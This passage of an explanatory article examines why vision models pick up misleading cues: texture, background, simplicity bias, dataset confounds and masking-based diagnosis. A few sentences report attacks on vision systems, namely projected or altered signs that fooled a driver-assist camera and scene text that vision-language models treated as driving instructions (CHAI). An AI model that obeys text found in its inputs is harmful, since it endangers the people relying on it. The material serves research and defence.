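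ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy under a 6-by-6 shuffle. The shuffle leaves the texture inside each piece untouched, so texture alone was clearly not enough for the model. It lost only a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture. The small drop under the 3-by-3 shuffle is consistent with Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks need little of the overall arrangement.

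The 6-by-6 shuffle is an imprecise test, because it also disrupts the global arrangement and adds many artificial edges where the pieces meet. Some modern training methods hide or rearrange parts of pictures, so models trained that way may already have been trained on similar images. Even so, the two ResNet-50 rows show that training can greatly change the cues a network uses without any change in its design. MobileNetV3, a compact design, did not share the improvement. It kept only 21.7 per cent of its accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle, so small networks may not behave like the best large ones.

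How much a model relies on each cue also depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical models depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture, presumably because fields and housing estates look like patterns from above. A finding about cats and elephants may therefore not apply well to a detector trained on roads.

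Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further problem in how researchers score the repainted pictures. Scoring usually counts only the 16 categories in the experiment and ignores the rest of the 1,000 labels. When convolutional networks could use every label, their answers matched the shape for 4 per cent of the pictures, the texture for 21 per cent, and neither for the other three quarters. People also struggled, and often disagreed about what the texture was supposed to be.

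A ratio also hides how well a model uses either cue. A model that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias, 80 per cent, as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues made new pictures that isolate one cue each, and scored a model by where the right label comes in its full ranking. For N pictures, with the right label in place rᵢ for picture i, sensitivity to a cue is

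(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

A label ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01. Calculating this score separately for shape and texture shows whether a model has become better at shape or only worse at texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new pictures, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the repainted ones. Kim and colleagues chose half their categories because shape identifies them and half because texture does, so the even result partly reflects that choice. The older claim that such networks are strongly biased towards texture now looks overstated, but the claim that they rely on small-scale detail has held up much better.

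Kim and colleagues also mention an iPod and a comic book, a pair that resembles the trailer and the billboard. The iPod and the comic book are both rectangular, so a network that used only the overall outline, and not the detail inside it, would constantly confuse them. For a trailer, the equivalent detail would be wheels, marker lights, door hinges and the gap underneath. A blank white side shows little of this detail, so a network may have to rely on edges that a billboard also has.

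### Newer models can use the whole arrangement

The strongest test of global shape uses pictures that work like anagrams. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces. Each set forms one animal or object in one order and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model cannot use local detail to tell them apart. It scores a point only if it names both correctly, which guessing would achieve less than 2 per cent of the time.

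Doshi and colleagues gave 86 models an anagram test. A Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6 per cent. SigLIP, which has a similar transformer design but learned by matching pictures to text, scored 77.8 per cent, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4 and 75.0 per cent). The best models scored nearly as well as people. Accuracy on an ordinary test is therefore a very poor guide to whether a model uses global shape. Shape bias is not a reliable guide either, because training on repainted pictures raised it substantially but barely changed the anagram score.

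Other recent work also mostly finds that current models can use shape, but does not show that they always do. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether recent transformers can separate an object from its background by shape alone, and found that most can. They use cues that people also use, such as whether one region surrounds another and whether its outline bulges outwards. The study concludes that shape is sufficient for this task, but leaves open whether the models also use texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, reports that standard vision encoders still rely more on texture when it conflicts with shape, and that guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape. This result also comes from images in which shape and texture conflict, so Kim and colleagues' objections may apply to it.

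Vision-language models rely on shape more than the older networks do, but less than people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases of about 53 to 74 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, which were shown the repainted pictures and asked to choose from a list of labels. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on its accuracy. The cue such a model relies on therefore depends partly on the prompt.

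Those models are now old, but *BareBones* (2026) found a similar weakness in more recent ones. It compared how well 26 vision-language models recognised ordinary pictures and silhouettes of the same things. On a collection of objects with intricate outlines, Qwen2-VL 7B fell from 78.8 per cent on pictures to 54.7 per cent on silhouettes, and LLaVA 1.5 13B fell from 69.5 to 39.3 per cent. For 137 of 200 bird species, none of the models recognised any silhouette. The bird results are weaker evidence than the object results that these models recognise much less when only the outline is left, because many bird species differ mainly in their plumage, which a silhouette removes.

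An explanation based on "rectangular shape" has to specify the model. The phrase probably means edges and corners in a convolutional network from the 2010s, but it could mean the whole panel in a recent transformer trained with text.

### Background and company

Image classifiers also use the background of a picture, such as the sky behind a trailer. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille, who removed the object from each test picture. Networks still named the missing object from the background alone more often than they would have by chance.

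In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much image classifiers rely on the background. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. Networks that saw only a background did better than chance. When the researchers chose the most harmful background for each object, networks mislabelled up to 87.5 per cent of the objects they had classified correctly without that background. Randomly chosen backgrounds did much less damage. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

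That trend seems to have continued in at least some newer models. Doshi and colleagues report that models with high anagram scores also favour the foreground over the background. A network that can put an object's parts together presumably relies less on the background. But the background might still decide the classification when an object has few distinctive parts, such as a plain white panel.

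### People on a bus, a sign on a tree

Models can also fail to use surroundings when they should. People in the street can tell that a person printed on the side of a bus is an advertisement, because the image is flat, cropped and framed by the vehicle. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows an object detector reporting the people in a bus advertisement as real people. Another detector did the same with people on a billboard. Both are false detections, like the one Li Auto described.

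Nassi and colleagues then tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial windscreen camera that warns the driver through a small display but doesn't control the car. They projected traffic signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The camera accepted the signs in their normal colours and in colours that no real traffic sign has. It also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

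In a further test, the researchers changed one of the winning numbers in a lottery advertisement to 30, stuck the advertisement to the back of a car, and followed the car with the camera. The camera reported a 30 km/h speed limit. It also reported a 50 km/h limit, from a number the researchers had not altered.

In tests by Nassi and colleagues, wrong colours and a leafy background did not stop the camera from accepting a sign. The researchers conclude that the camera classifies signs by shape and ignores colour and context, which is more than the tests support. The display shows only whether the camera accepted a sign, not how confident it was, so colour and context might have lowered the confidence score without bringing it below the threshold. "Shape" is also vague here, because a number inside a circle may be enough without the rest of the sign.

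If several cues contribute to a classifier's score, that could explain why backgrounds have a large effect in one experiment and none in another. A change of background can reverse a close decision, while a clear picture of a person or a speed limit sign can outweigh surroundings that make no sense. Many detectors also learn to find objects in many different places, so their training does little to make them reject an object in an odd place. A realistic van on a billboard can be told apart from a real one mostly by the frame around it, its size and its height above the road.

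In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) had the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, flag anomalies in simulated driving scenes. It flagged 62 per cent of frames with an object that did not belong on the road, such as a robot, but only 30 per cent of those with a truck carrying traffic lights and 12 per cent of those with a stop sign on a billboard. Its false alarm rate was only 3 to 8 per cent. The simulated graphics and the few examples in the prompt may have lowered its detection rates, and newer models may do better. Still, the results fit the tests on detectors, since strange objects were easier to spot than familiar objects in a place where they meant something else.

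### Unusual poses

Classifiers can also fail to recognise a familiar object when it is rotated. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of objects that classifiers recognised easily from their usual angles, then rotated and moved them. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, gave the wrong label for 97 per cent of the poses they sampled. It labelled a school bus as a punching bag or a snowplough, and a fire engine as a bobsleigh, often with confidence scores close to 100 per cent.

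Most of those poses would occur only in a serious crash, so 97 per cent is not an error rate for traffic. The result also comes from an older generation of networks. It does show that texture and colour were not enough for the network to label the objects correctly. The bus was still yellow and had its windows, but its edges met the camera at angles that were rare or absent in the training images. An overturned lorry, which is an ordinary road hazard, presents the same difficulty. A truck seen exactly side-on presents a milder version for a system trained mostly on trucks seen from behind.

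### Written words

Some image classifiers rely on text that appears in the picture. CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with a written list of labels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP labelled a photograph of an apple "Granny Smith" with a score of 85.6 per cent. When they stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on the apple, the label changed to "iPod", with a score of 99.7 per cent.

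Reading text in images helps a model that learns from captions, because the words on a shop front or packet often name the thing in the picture. But it can mislead the model when the words name something other than the object, such as "bread" on the side of a bakery's delivery van. An older classifier trained only on category labels would be less likely to connect the letters with their meaning, but it could still associate the look of large lettering with billboards.

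*CHAI*, presented by Burbano and colleagues in 2026, showed that text on signs could also change the driving decisions of vision-language models. The model may identify every object correctly and still make the wrong decision, because it treats writing in the scene as an instruction.

### Cues people cannot see

A person could point to any of the cues described so far. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that a network can also learn from patterns too faint for people to notice. They started with small photographs in ten classes and a network trained to classify them. They altered each photograph very slightly, just enough for the network to assign it to another, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels made no sense, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.

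A new network trained on this collection alone correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary photographs, when guessing would have given about 10 per cent. The labels in its training set contradicted the visible content of the pictures, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns, and these must also predict the class in ordinary photographs. A network that uses them is doing what it was trained to do, because they help it name things correctly.

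A camera, its settings and the software that saves the file leave invisible traces in the pixels that have nothing to do with the object. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the features of existing vision encoders. It could predict properties such as the make of the camera and the strength of the JPEG compression far better than chance, so the encoders had kept this information without being trained to.

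Researchers suspected that information about how a picture was taken or processed had been useful to models in training, because different subjects tend to be photographed differently. In a huge collection of captioned web pictures, for example, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test the idea, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They then made several versions of the dataset, each with a different share of pictures recompressed using their class's combination and the rest using a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

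When the compression setting was more strongly linked to the class, the network kept more information about compression, and this interfered more with the labels it assigned. A strong link lowered its accuracy on the original test pictures but raised it on test pictures with the same link built in, as expected if the network was using compression as a shortcut. The network also became better at detecting traces that the researchers had not manipulated, including those that reveal the make of the camera.

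In the original ImageNet, the link between compression and class is weak. Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and artificial links about twice as strong caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Camera traces alone are therefore unlikely to explain why a network calls a trailer a billboard. They could contribute if, for example, most of the trucks in a training set came from dashboard cameras and most of the billboards from phones. No one looking at the misclassified picture would see that cue, and resizing or resaving the picture could change it.

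## Why does training teach the wrong cue?

Training favours any cue that helps to predict the labels in the training pictures. Such cues can include sky behind a panel, large lettering and even a camera's compression settings. If most of the billboards stand against the sky and most of the trailers don't, a network that responds to sky gets a lower average penalty than one that doesn't.

This explains why a network uses a poor cue when the pictures contain no better one. But pictures often do contain a better cue, such as a trailer's wheels, and the network may still use the poor one, partly because networks learn some cues faster than others.

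### Two cues in a small model

Suppose a model labels pictures "billboard" or "trailer" using only two numbers, and half the pictures show each object. The first number, x₁, describes the surroundings and is +1 for sky and −1 for road. It indicates the correct label in 95 per cent of the pictures. The second, x₂, describes what is under the panel and is +0.5 for posts and −0.5 for wheels. It indicates the correct label in every picture, but its magnitude is smaller because posts and wheels fill little of the picture.

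The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "billboard" the probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is the softmax for two labels whose logits differ by z. Both weights start at zero. For each weight, a training step averages (t − p)x over all the pictures and adds the result to the weight. Here t is 1 for a billboard and 0 for a trailer, and x is the cue that the weight multiplies.

In the first step, p is 0.5 for every picture. The weight for the surroundings grows by 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and the weight for posts and wheels grows by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the less reliable cue already has the larger weight. Its lead in z is even larger, because the model multiplies each weight by the size of its cue again, which gives 0.45 for the surroundings and 0.125 for posts and wheels.

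| Steps | Surroundings' share of z | Posts' or wheels' share of z | Probability of the right label, cues agree | Probability of the right label, cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 2.07 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| about 86 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Until about the 86th step, the model is right whenever the cues agree and wrong whenever they conflict, so its accuracy stays at 95 per cent. Progress is slow because the model soon assigns a high probability to the right label for most pictures, which leaves little penalty to reduce. By step 40, the weight for posts and wheels is growing at about a seventh of its original rate. If training stopped then, the model would score 95 per cent on pictures like the training ones, but only 50 per cent on pictures where the surroundings indicated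 the right label half the time.

The surroundings are "easy" here only because their number is larger. If both numbers were 1, the first step would add 0.45 for the surroundings and 0.50 for the reliable cue, so the reliable cue would lead from the start. In this example the reliable cue eventually overtakes the surroundings even with its smaller number, but in some experiments with real neural networks it never does.

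### Simple cues beat reliable ones

Neural networks trained in the usual way tend to find simple solutions, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between two classes. If low values of a cue always mean one class and high values the other, one piece is enough. In the paper's most complex cues, the classes alternate in seven bands, so the boundary needs six pieces.

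Researchers trained small networks on data with one simple cue, which was right 95 per cent of the time, and many complex seven-band cues, each of which was always right. The networks scored about 95 per cent on new data. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue so that it no longer matched the label, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When they removed the simple cue from training, the same networks learned the complex cues and scored 100 per cent, which showed that they were large enough and had enough data to do so. Trying many learning rates and other training settings did not stop the networks from relying on the simple cue when it was present.

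The 5 per cent of exceptions did not force the networks to learn a better cue, presumably because the networks memorised them one by one. The networks were right on 98 to nearly 100 per cent of their training data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions. Once they had, little penalty remained to make them learn anything more general.

Shah and colleagues also made pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, learned to use only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random left their logits essentially unchanged, even though one of the four designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicle halves alone. A network that uses only the digit will still be confident when the vehicle contradicts the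 digit.

A digit pasted above a truck is a much cleaner cue than anything in a road scene. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used such half-artificial pictures because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in them. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the misleading cues in natural pictures are the simple ones.

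The strength of the bias also depends on how the weights are updated. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained networks on the same kind of picture, but the digit matched the correct label only 95 per cent of the time. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for image models, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Accuracy on the worst combination of digit and vehicle was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Both are far worse than guessing, so both networks still mostly followed the digit.

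Then Vasudeva and colleagues kept each network's features and retrained only its final layer, on pictures where the digit was no help. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 71.0 per cent for SGD and 84.7 per cent for Adam. A network said to have "learned the wrong cue" may therefore have computed the right one too. Even the SGD network had computed features that could separate cars from trucks fairly well, but its original final layer gave them too little weight.

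### Predictive cues and available cues

Simplicity is one of the things that make a cue easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how predictive a cue is, meaning how often it indicates the right label in training, and how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input.

In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. When both colours predicted it correctly 90 per cent of the time, ResNet-18 relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. With a large enough circle, the model relied more on the circle even when the square was more reliable. Size matters for the trailer too, because sky and road usually fill much more of a picture than wheels do.

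The researchers found a similar preference in photographs of birds against land or water. They kept the bird's appearance 99 per cent predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the statistically best classifier would have. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved the network's accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong label.

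Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. They describe each cue by its scale a and by μ, the distance of each class's average from the dividing line, which is larger for more predictive cues. A purely linear network showed no bias towards the cue with the larger scale. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was more sensitive to whichever cue had the larger product aμ. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, compared with 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. By this formula, the less predictive cue has more influence once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its strength, and its proof relies on approximations, including the assumption that there is very little variation within each class.

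That last assumption matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that real pictures vary a lot within a group, and show that even linear networks can then keep a preference for shortcuts. They treat what a network learns as a set of separate patterns. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the fraction of the original error that remains in pattern i after time t is

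exp(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ, called an eigenvalue, measures how strongly the pattern runs through the training data. If one pattern has four times the eigenvalue of another, 32 per cent of the error in the weaker pattern remains when only 1 per cent is left in the stronger. Shortcuts get large eigenvalues when most of the training pictures contain them.

In the two-cue model, the early lead of the easy cue eventually disappeared. Lim and colleagues show that a lead can also last. In the simplest case they analyse, a group of similar pictures ends up with an influence of

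πm / (s² + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the training set, m is the distance of its average from zero, and s² is the variation within groups. Suppose that billboards against the sky make up 47.5 per cent of the pictures and billboards against the road 2.5 per cent. If m and s² are both 1, the first group has an influence of 0.32 and the second only 0.02. If there is no variation within groups, both have an influence of 1. So a rare group loses influence mainly when its pictures differ a lot from one another, as photographs of roads do.

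### A formal definition of a shortcut

Some researchers use "shortcut" differently from Geirhos and colleagues, to mean a cue that does not cause the label. Others mean a cue that tiny changes to the picture can disrupt. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) propose a definition for tasks with two labels that compares two cues in a particular model.

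They first take all the pairs of pictures that differ in A but share B. For each pair, they record 1 if the model gives both pictures the same label and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract 1 if the true labels are the same. The average is S_A. They calculate S_B in the same way from the pairs that differ in B but share A. Cue A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A is less than S_B, and the size of the bias is

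(S_B − S_A) / 2

For example, in the two-cue model after ten steps, let A be the surroundings and B be the posts or wheels. Two trailers, one against the sky and one against the road, differ only in A. The model gives them different labels although their true labels are the same, so S_A is −1. A trailer and a billboard that both stand against the sky differ only in B. The model gives them the same label although their true labels differ, so S_B is +1. The bias is 1, the largest possible. Once posts and wheels outweigh the surroundings, every label is right, so both averages and the bias are 0.

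Under this definition, a cue can be a shortcut for one model and harmless in another trained on the same pictures. Testing whether a cue is a shortcut also requires pictures in which the cues conflict. Li and colleagues prove that a cue that always matches the true label can never be a shortcut. They also prove that if such a cue exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut relative to it. This second result does not guarantee that a person could find that shortcut in the picture, because their definition of a cue is broad enough to include the model's own output.

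Li and colleagues also followed a network as it learned to sort red and green handwritten digits. Colour, which matched the label 90 per cent of the time, accounted for 25 per cent of the variation among the pixels, against 17 per cent for the digit. The network learned colour first, and the digit became dominant later. Their theory predicts that computing each update from a small random batch of pictures favours the reliable cue, while using the whole training set favours the shortcut. In their test, small batches gave slightly higher accuracy, 98.06 per cent against 97.10. The proof also assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two cues. Small batches evidently don't guarantee that a network will learn the reliable cue, since Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias in networks trained with SGD, which uses them.

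### ADNet and the back of the truck

Hossari, Dev and colleagues (2018) built *ADNet*, a network that finds video frames containing billboards so that editors can replace the advertisements. They started with VGG-19, already trained on ImageNet, and gave it two possible answers, billboard and no billboard. It classified 94 per cent of the test images correctly. Its errors included mistaking the back of a truck, a stand for solar panels and a road sign for billboards. Hossari and colleagues attribute these errors to the objects' shape, which resembles that of a regular four-sided billboard.

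Shape is a reasonable explanation because it is visible, the three objects share it, and it would have been a useful cue in training. Looking for a four-sided panel works well for telling billboards from photographs of dogs and dinner plates, and the cue fails only when something else with four sides fills enough of the picture. Like other networks derived from VGG-19, this one may respond to straight edges and corners more than to the whole outline.

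But the images with billboards also differed from the others in their source. Hossari and colleagues took their images from two public collections: Mapillary Vistas, a set of street scenes, and Microsoft COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They write that most of the billboard images came from Mapillary, but their table shows that all of them did. The test set had the following makeup.

| Collection | With a billboard | Without a billboard |
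|---|---|---|
| Mapillary | 2,761 | 106 |
| COCO | 0 | 2,778 |

A model could get 98.1 per cent of the test images right without recognising billboards at all, by labelling every Mapillary image "billboard" and every COCO image "no billboard". That rule would be right on 2,761 + 2,778 = 5,539 of the 5,645 images, whereas ADNet achieved 94 per cent. Hossari and colleagues do not report the 98.1 per cent figure, which is calculated from their table. The same rule would have been right on 97.7 per cent of the training images, so training would have favoured any cue that helped to tell the collections apart.

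Networks can learn to tell which collection a picture came from. Torralba and Efros set computers this task in 2011, and according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), simple classifiers could do it from basic image descriptors, such as a summary of the directions of edges. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a modern network picked the right one of three large web collections for 84.7 per cent of new images, when guessing would be right a third of the time. Those collections all covered a broad range of subjects. Street scenes and everyday photographs should be easier to separate, since tarmac, lane markings and rows of buildings would identify many of the street scenes.

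A network that relied on street scenery could have made the errors Hossari and colleagues show, because trucks, road signs and some solar panels appear in streets. The paper does not identify which collection the misclassified pictures came from, but even a COCO photograph of a truck on a road would contain many of the same cues. The 106 street scenes without a billboard would be the most informative pictures. If ADNet had classified nearly all of them as billboards, scenery would be the likelier cue, but the paper gives no separate score for them.

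Some of the evidence counts against scenery as the whole explanation. ADNet's accuracy of 94 per cent means roughly 340 errors, while the rule based on the collection makes only 106, so ADNet was not simply following that rule. Inception-v3, which Hossari and colleagues trained for comparison, scored only 56 per cent, and always answering "no billboard" would have scored 51.1 per cent. Inception-v3 had not learned to tell the two collections apart, which would have brought it close to 98 per cent, so a network does not always learn a cue that is present in the data. However, the score is so low that training may simply have failed, perhaps because the researchers used the same settings as for ADNet. In that case, the score would be weak evidence about the cues ADNet used.

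In this dataset, four-sided shape and street scenery are confounded, so ADNet may have used either or both. Hossari and colleagues may well be right about shape, but their results do not establish it. Testing ADNet on billboards outside street scenes and on streets without billboards would begin to separate the two cues. More test images from the same two sources would not help much.

### Things with no label and scenes that are rare

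Whether a cue works well in training depends on what else is in the training set. One example is the neon sign that a network classified as a television. Giulivi and colleagues had adapted the network, a ResNet-50, to PASCAL VOC, a collection with a small number of everyday classes. They suggest that the training pictures may have contained few or no neon signs. If so, using a bright rectangle as a cue for "television" would have caused almost no errors in training, because hardly any pictures contained a bright rectangle that was something else.

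Giulivi and colleagues trained a second network to rebuild pictures from the first network's features, and its reconstruction of the sign looked like a screen. This suggests that the features resembled those of a television, but the second network had learned what pictures usually look like and may have filled in details itself. The reconstruction also doesn't show whether the brightness, the edges or something else raised the television score. Giulivi and colleagues recommend using such pictures to decide what training data to collect, and a hint about the cause is enough for that.

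Adding more classes and pictures cannot cover every scene. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) considers a world of 10²⁰ possible images, of which a collection of a billion would contain only one in every 100 billion. Networks regularly label new pictures correctly, so this low coverage is less of a problem than it seems. They have difficulty with combinations that are rare in training and for which the usual cues point to the wrong label, such as a white trailer standing across a motorway with sky behind it.

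Averaging gives such pictures little influence. Suppose one training picture in 10,000 shows a trailer across the road, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 1 per cent. The penalty for that picture is 4.6, but it adds only 0.00046 to the average. Raising the probability of the correct label from 95.0 to 95.1 per cent on all the other pictures would lower the average by about 0.001, more than twice that amount. A large network can eventually make both improvements, but it may memorise the one trailer instead of learning to look for wheels.

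## How can inputs and outputs reveal the cue behind an error?

A company may keep a vision model's weights and training pictures private, but outside testers can often still submit pictures and read the labels and scores the model returns. With this access, they can run experiments on the model by changing the pictures in a planned way.

Suppose a model labels a picture of a trailer "billboard". The tester first tries to reproduce the error by submitting the same file again, then copies shifted by a few pixels, then neighbouring frames if the picture came from a video. If a tiny shift removes the error, something as large as the sky behind the trailer is unlikely to be the whole cause. The tester then lists the possible cues, such as the square corners, the blank white side, the sky and the lack of visible wheels, and changes each one while keeping the others fixed. Finally, the tester makes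 the same changes to many other pictures.

It helps to work out in advance what result to expect if each cue is responsible. If the sky is raising the billboard score, replacing it with trees should lower the score even though the trailer is the same. If the corners are responsible, the trees should make little difference. Photographing the trailer from lower down would be a poor test because it both puts more sky behind the trailer and changes its outline.

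### Covering the corners of the trailer

In the invented example, the logits were 2.0 for "trailer", 3.0 for "billboard" and 1.0 for "sky". Suppose the tester covers the four corners of the trailer's side with small grey patches. The billboard logit falls to 1.8 and the other two stay the same.

| Label | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | exp(logit) after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
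| trailer | 2.0 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.46 |
| billboard | 3.0 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.37 |
| sky | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 |

The label changes to "trailer". This occlusion test shows that the wrong label depended on something the patches altered, but not that the model was responding to a rectangle. Each patch hides a corner, two short stretches of edge and a little of the sky, and any of these could have supported the billboard score. The tester can narrow down the cause by placing patches of the same size on the middle of the trailer's side, and then on the sky well away from it. If those patches lower the billboard logit by only 0.1, the large drop came from covering something near the corners, not from covering that much of the picture.

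A change in label is a cruder measure than a change in score. "Billboard" led "trailer" by 1.0, so a drop of 1.2 switches the label but a drop of 0.9 doesn't, though the two drops are nearly the same size. A tester who records only labels would count only the first as a success.

Many models return probabilities but not logits. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the tester can calculate that "billboard" went from 1.0 ahead of "trailer" to 0.2 behind. But the probabilities after the corners were covered would be the same if the billboard logit had stayed at 3.0 and the other two had each risen by 1.2. Without the logits, the tester can't tell whether the corners counted in favour of "billboard" or against the other labels.

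### Necessary cues and sufficient cues

A cue is necessary for an error if removing the cue makes the error go away, and sufficient if the cue alone produces the error. The tester can check whether the corners are necessary by covering them, and whether they are sufficient by showing the model only the corners on a plain background.

A cue can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, two models might both give the trailer a billboard logit of 3.0 when the corners and the sky are visible, and 1.5 when both are hidden. The trailer logit is always 2.0, so the error goes away whenever the billboard logit falls below 2.0.

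| Visible in the picture | Billboard logit, model A | Billboard logit, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Corners and sky | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Corners only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Sky only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Either cue alone is enough to cause model A's error. Hiding one cue at a time therefore changes nothing, because the other keeps the score up, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered. Model B makes its error only when both cues are present, so covering the corners corrects the label. A tester who covered only the corners might blame them alone.

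Changing one cue at a time is a good start, but the tester also needs to try combinations. If each cue is either changed or left alone, two cues have four combinations and ten have 1,024, so testers often try a random sample.

### Random masking

The best-known method of this kind is RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of a picture thousands of times and record the score of one label each time. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. For N masks, the value of pixel λ is

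S(λ) = [f(I ⊙ M₁)M₁(λ) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N)M_N(λ)] / (N × p)

where I is the picture, Mᵢ is a mask with a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying the picture by the mask pixel by pixel. The function f is the model's score for the label, and p is the average value of the masks. With many masks, S(λ) approaches the average score over the masked pictures in which λ is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this description is exact only if every mask value is 0 or 1.

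RISE makes each mask by randomly switching the cells of a coarse grid on or off, smoothly enlarging the grid to the size of the picture, and shifting it by a random amount. It uses a coarse grid because hiding pixels independently would create far too many combinations to sample, and because small changes to scattered pixels can greatly change a model's score. The smooth enlargement avoids adding sharp edges.

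Suppose the masks for models A and B hide the corners half the time and, independently, the sky half the time. A billboard logit of 3.0 gives a probability of 0.67, and one of 1.5 gives 0.31.

| | Average billboard probability, corners visible | Average over all masks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The results for the sky are the same. Random masking therefore detects the cues that model A uses, which hiding one cue at a time would miss. But corners and sky stand out by the same amount in both models, so the heatmap can't show whether either cue alone is enough or both are needed. The individual results do show this, but the tester has to look at them before RISE averages them into a single value for each pixel.

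A heatmap also shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 also reported a cow. Using RISE, they traced the evidence for "cow" to the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training pictures may have contained few black sheep. Colour is a plausible cue, but the heatmap would look much the same if the sheep's posture had caused the error. Recolouring the sheep would help to show which cue was responsible.

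To check a heatmap, researchers can remove pixels from the picture, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and measure how quickly the model's score falls. This roughly tests whether those pixels are necessary for the score. They can also add the pixels back in the same order and measure how quickly the score rises, which is closer to testing whether the pixels are sufficient. They add them to a heavily blurred copy of the picture because, on a blank canvas, the model may label the first region "balloon" if it happens to be oval.

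### Random masking for object detectors

A detector returns many boxes instead of a single list of scores, so there is no obvious number to put into the RISE formula. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this by measuring how closely the detector's output on a masked picture matches the detection they want to explain. Their method, D-RISE, gives each candidate box the score

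s = overlap × class similarity × objectness

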